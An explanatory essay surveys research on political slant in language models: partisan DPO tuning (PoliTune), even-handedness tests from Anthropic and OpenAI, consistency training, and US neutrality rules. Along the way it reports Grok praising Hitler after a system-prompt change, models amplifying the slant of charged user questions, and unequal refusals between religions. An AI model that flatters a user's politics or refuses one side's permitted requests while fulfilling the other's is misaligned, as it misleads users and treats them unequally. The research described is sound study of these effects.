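A developer may want a model to reliably take a chosen political side or to treat opposing sides alike. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments with DPO showed that it is fairly easy to train small models to take a side. Training a model to be even-handed is harder, partly because people disagree about what even-handedness requires.

Removing a political slant and choosing a new one require different training data. A partisan dataset needs answers that take the same side on many issues, and a person can check each answer by reading it. Even-handedness depends on how a model's answers compare with each other, so a person has to read more than one to check it.

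To remove a political slant, developers need examples that are each balanced, as many of the ChatGPT answers in WildChat were, or a reward that penalises unequal treatment. An equal mix of left-wing and right-wing answers wouldn't solve the problem, because an assistant given supervised fine-tuning on it would tend to side with the left half the time and with the right the other half.

Developers can also add instructions to the *system prompt*, text that the model receives before a conversation starts. This changes the model's answers without further training, and developers can undo it quickly.

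### Training a model to take a side

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) gave an early demonstration of partisan tuning with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their right-wing text came from posts on Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and their left-wing text came from Democratic-leaning communities on Reddit. They used Llama 3 70B to filter out posts with no clear ideology and to write, for each remaining post, an instruction that the post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones.

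Many of the posts were badly written, so the researchers also had Llama 3 70B write pairs of opposed answers for DPO. The right-leaning set has 2,800 pairs and the left-leaning set has 2,300. In one right-leaning pair about choosing reliable sources, the preferred answer relies on Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected answer relies on *The New York Times* and the BBC.

GPT-4 scored the models' answers during training, from 0 for strongly left to 20 for strongly right. Right-leaning training raised the scores to nearly 20, and left-leaning training lowered them. The models' positions on the Political Compass Test shifted in the same directions. Training on the raw posts without instructions worked less well.

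The evidence is thin by current standards. Agiza and colleagues show the shift in charts without giving numbers, and the five prompts that GPT-4 scored include the same question twice. Their sample answers show how a questionnaire can mislead. One tuned Llama model strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, which the Political Compass Test treats as a right-wing answer. But the model's stated reasons were stagnant wages and the need for a more equitable economy.

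### One language changes the others

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* compares left and right more cleanly because both sets of training data use the same sentences. The researchers took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. They turned each statement into two questions about whether the model agrees, one for each order of the answer options, which gave 20,000 examples.

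In the left-wing version, the preferred reply was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones. The right-wing version reversed this. In both versions, half of the preferred replies were agreements, so a model couldn't do well just by always agreeing. The researchers trained Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, and Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. They then tested both models with the 239 voting advice statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

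The training data were entirely in English, but the models' opinions shifted in all five languages. Afterwards, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama showed one only on the welfare state, after right-wing training. A company that tunes a model's politics in English will probably also change its answers in French and German.

This may not hold for less similar languages, since all five are Western European languages with plenty of training text. Waight and colleagues found that scripted Chinese news affected Llama's answers more in Chinese than in English.

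Both models moved in the intended direction on most issues, but they moved much further to the right than to the left. The researchers attribute this to the models already leaning left. For example, if a model gives left-wing answers 70 percent of the time and training shifts the log-odds by 2 in either direction, training it to the left would raise that share to about 95 percent, while training it to the right would lower it to about 24 percent.

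| | Left-wing answers | Score (−1 left, 1 right) | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | −0.40 | |
| After left-wing training | 95% | −0.89 | 0.49 |
| After right-wing training | 24% | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The same push moves the score almost twice as far to the right as to the left because there is more room on that side. The larger shift therefore doesn't show that right-wing views are easier to teach. It is evidence against the idea that language models' left lean is too firmly built in for tuning to reverse.

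The reversal was less complete when the researchers asked for short opinionated statements on topics such as privatisation and policing. Almost all versions of the models still leaned left, including those with right-wing training, though these leaned left the least. The agree-or-disagree questions in the test closely resembled the training examples, while the writing task did not, so the training seems to have mainly changed answers of the kind it covered.

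The models shifted less when the researchers selected manifesto statements using a general left-right scale, without matching them to the eight policy issues in the test. This was probably because many of the statements concerned unrelated subjects.

### Grok

These partisan models, like Rozado's RightwingGPT and LeftwingGPT, were experiments. Among commercial assistants, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has had its politics adjusted most publicly. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler on X. xAI removed the line, apologised, and blamed instructions given to the bot rather than the underlying language model.

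If that account is right, the episode shows how much a prompt can do but reveals little about Grok's training. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, five of them mainstream, with political quizzes. It found that chatbots had not changed much in response to politics in Washington, with Grok the one notable exception. An outside test like this can detect such a change, but it can't show whether the company altered the prompt, the fine-tuning data or the reward.

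### How companies measure even-handedness

Other large developers say they want their assistants to favour neither side. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it attributed the historical left lean of leading models to the types of training data available on the internet. That explanation places the cause in pretraining and leaves out post-training data, which in Olmo's case leaned further left than the web text.

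Anthropic explains in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it writes down character traits and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to acknowledge the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views. The system prompt on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, repeats the instruction to be even-handed.

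The company's test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing political perspectives, such as an essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would get a low score if the model wrote three full paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

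| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Claude's system prompt included instructions to do what the test measures, while GPT-5 had no system prompt, so their results aren't fully comparable. But Gemini came first without a system prompt, so prompts can't explain the whole ranking.

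A more obvious worry is that Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude. Anthropic checked this by having other models grade some of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of the even-handedness judgements, while people in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. But the models could agree because they share a bias, and models from different companies do tend to have similar politics.

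The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether this counts as unequal treatment. It probably should, since a user who gets a list of considerations instead of the persuasive essay they asked for has received less help.

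Newer Claude models have scored slightly higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026, the company reported 99 percent for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site couldn't find how many prompts or which grader Anthropic used.

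The site also ran its own test with a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge rated two of the Claude 5.5 models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That is consistent with a rate of 99 percent, but even a perfect result on 36 pairs would be consistent with a true rate of about 90 percent.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead grades one answer at a time. The test has about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The neutral question on immigration, for example, is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The most charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded, and the most charged liberal version includes a reference to racist border militarisation.

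GPT-5 graded the answers on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing political questions without a good reason

The bias score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, and the company says GPT-5 is about 30 percent less biased than its earlier models. The grading is strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

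The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and most of the bias appeared on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. Part of a model's political lean may therefore be a tendency to agree with users, especially those on the left.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because most people ask ChatGPT about other things, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 concerned politics, nearly 1 percent of the political responses could be biased.

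### Rewarding consistency

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests miss much of the problem. It defines bias as inconsistent treatment, so a person who dislikes all animals equally isn't biased against cats. The paper focuses mainly on slants that can't be seen in any single answer, such as adding caveats to only one side's arguments.

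Word order alone can slant a sentence. "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" leaves a worse impression than "While his speech included several controversial claims, it was received well." Slant can also appear across whole responses. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed harms that included abuse, colonialism and patriarchy. When given the same request about Islam, it declined to write a blanket attack on any religion and offered a narrower critique.

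The researchers built a test from 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles for the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. The model has to argue both for and against each one. A judge model then gives two scores:

- *Sentiment Consistency* measures how similar the rhetoric is across a pair. The judge looks for 38 techniques of slanting a text, such as choosing unrepresentative examples, and rates each pair as having no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
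- *Helpfulness Consistency* measures how directly the model does what the user asked.

A model needs to be helpful as well as balanced in its rhetoric, since one that hedges everything would be balanced but of little use. A model that argues fiercely for whatever the user wants would be helpful, but it might use slanted rhetoric for one side.

The helpfulness score's name is a little misleading, because the judge rates each answer separately and the score is the average of those ratings. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would score 50 percent, the same as a model that half-helps both. Only a score near 100 percent guarantees equal treatment.

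### How the training works

For each training topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer to serve as reference points. It then places the trained model's answer on a scale from 1, for the most left-leaning, to 5, for the most right-leaning. An answer at 3, midway between the references, earns the most. The judge also rates how helpful the answer is, and the reward multiplies the two:

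reward = balance × helpfulness.

Multiplying the two parts of the reward keeps the reward for empty answers low. The following example uses invented values for both parts.

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Slightly slanted but helpful | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
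| Balanced but broken | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Multiplying the scores gives a broken answer no reward, whereas adding them would give it half the maximum. An evasive answer also receives far less than a helpful one with a slight slant. On a separate set of prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B with reinforcement learning on about 500 prompts of each kind. They used GPT-5.5 as the judge in the final test so that the model couldn't score well just by giving answers that Gemini rates highly. They also tested the model on Anthropic's published prompt pairs, which differ considerably from the training prompts.

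| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model beat every leading model in the study on all three measures. Its scores in the first two columns are somewhat inflated because the training reward and the test use the same list of slanting techniques. The rise from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's prompts is better evidence that the model learned a general habit.

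Prompting alone did not achieve this. Giving Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness instructions raised Sentiment Consistency but lowered Helpfulness Consistency at about the same rate.

### Removed or masked?

A model that passes these tests could still show a slant elsewhere. For example, chat models that praise a racial group can still judge its dialect harshly. Phan and colleagues offer some evidence that training can also reduce slant in areas it doesn't cover. They asked Qwen3 to choose between outcomes affecting the lives of different groups, and calculated how much it valued each group relative to a reference group. After training that didn't involve trading off lives, its valuations moved closer to equal in all four categories they report, and the average distance from equality fell by about a quarter to two thirds.

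However, this is the kind of forced choice that Khan and colleagues criticised. Training that rewards balance might change how a model handles any comparison between groups without changing much else. The effect on the model's policy preferences is also unclear, because the researchers describe them both as more centrist and as within the same range as before.

The experiment started from a finished chat model, so it doesn't show whether the training undid a leaning from pretraining or from Alibaba's post-training. The researchers also didn't test whether a little ordinary fine-tuning would bring the slant back, which would be a good way to tell whether the leaning was removed or only masked.

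### Why the tests disagree

GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent on Anthropic's prompts and 38 percent on Sentiment Consistency, although both tests compare answers to paired requests. The difference comes largely from the grading criteria. Two essays can satisfy Anthropic's criterion by being equally long and well supported, even if only one opens with a disclaimer. A score of 38 percent can also come mostly from slight bias, rather than from severe bias in 62 percent of the pairs. If slight bias earns half credit, a model with slight bias in three quarters of its pairs and frequent bias in the rest would get about the same score.

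In a 2026 audit, *The Washington Post* told chatbots to answer political questions in no more than 30 words, in language suited to a ninth-grader, and recorded which side's arguments appeared. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time. One critic reran the audit on two of the models and removed the restrictions step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
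|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the added instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without one-sided questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats take the left-leaning position and at least 30 percent of Republicans take the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, to which many conservatives would also say no.

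So the format caused much of the slant that the newspaper reported. In 30 words, a model hardly has room for two arguments and has to pick one. Its choice is still informative, because a model with no leaning should sometimes pick the right's argument. The critic also found that a leaning remained in the longer answers. On the questions in the last row, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least slightly, often while presenting both sides. The figure for Claude was 29.5 percent. The graders were newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so these numbers also depend on how those models grade balance.

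Writing tasks give similar results. IssueBench, a test by Röttger and colleagues, combines 212 political issues with thousands of templates for writing requests, such as a request for a blog post, drawn from real conversations. They found that models from different companies had very similar slants. On a subset of issues, all the models were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than Republican voters.

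No single score can show whether developers have removed a political slant. Suppose one assistant argues for whichever side the user requests, but gives left-wing answers when the user doesn't specify a side. It would do well on Anthropic's test, where most prompts specify a side, but badly in the newspaper's audit. OpenAI's test would also penalise it for amplifying charged questions. Suppose another assistant always gives a paragraph to each side, even when the user asks for a persuasive essay. It would do very well in the audit, but Phan and colleagues' judge would rate it as unhelpful.

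Scores also differ between versions of the same model. Grok 4 scored 96 percent when Anthropic ran its test, but Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent when Phan and colleagues used the same prompts. The settings may have differed, and the score doesn't show which side Grok 4.3 favoured. Still, the older result would have badly misled a buyer about the newer model.

Researchers can also ask users whether a model's answers seem slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Users' perceptions are a sensible check on language models used as graders, though users may also see an accurate answer as slanted because they dislike it.

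### Neutrality as a legal requirement

In the United States, the choice of measure now has commercial consequences. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on writing these principles into contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have to deal with the new procurement rules when complaints about bias can already be a serious business risk.

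The order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That would cover a product like the right-wing Llama model in *PoliTune*. The order is harder to apply to most of the leanings in chat models, because nobody seems to have chosen them. But removing such a leaning takes deliberate political training.

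### Can a trained position be neutral?

The best argument for calling a model neutral is that it applies the same standards to both sides, as a judge with strong opinions can. Developers can test this by swapping the sides in a request and comparing the responses. The test doesn't require anyone to locate the political centre, and it lets critics point to specific evidence of unequal treatment, such as two essays of unequal quality.

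But someone has to choose the pairs. Anyone who pairs Obama with Reagan assumes that the two deserve equally favourable treatment, and anyone who pairs Islam with Christianity in an American test ignores that Muslims are a small minority there. People who think these differences matter won't accept equal treatment as neutral. Neutrality is even harder to agree on where evidence favours one side. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so the company must decide which questions have a consensus. Some conservatives will see a left-wing slant if Claude treats the causes of climate change as settled, but treating them as open would misinform people.

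Another problem with training towards a midpoint is that the midpoint depends on the endpoints. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if their left-leaning and right-leaning reference answers are lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance. For example, if the left-leaning reference proposes a modest tax increase and the right-leaning one proposes abolishing income tax, the midpoint is a large tax cut. They also note that even with fair references, the middle position may not be the one most people would accept. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the policies that a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people, would recommend after deliberating.

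The political center also differs between countries and shifts over time. OpenAI drew many of its topics from American party platforms, and Anthropic's test focuses mainly on American debates. An answer midway between Democrats and Republicans on public healthcare would be well to the right in much of Europe. Tuning in English carries over to other languages, so an assistant balanced for Americans may give users in France and Germany answers that are off-center in their countries.

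Declining to give opinions is a choice about values. For example, one trait Anthropic has used in training is that it isn't the model's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. Many people would agree, but a campaigner who believes most voters tolerate a serious injustice would not, and neither would a teacher who thinks the point of education is to challenge students.

These objections count against the claim that a model has no political position. They are much weaker against a narrower claim, for example that a model writes equally good essays for both American parties on 150 topics. That claim can be true and useful to the people who rely on the model, even though choosing the parties and topics was a political decision.
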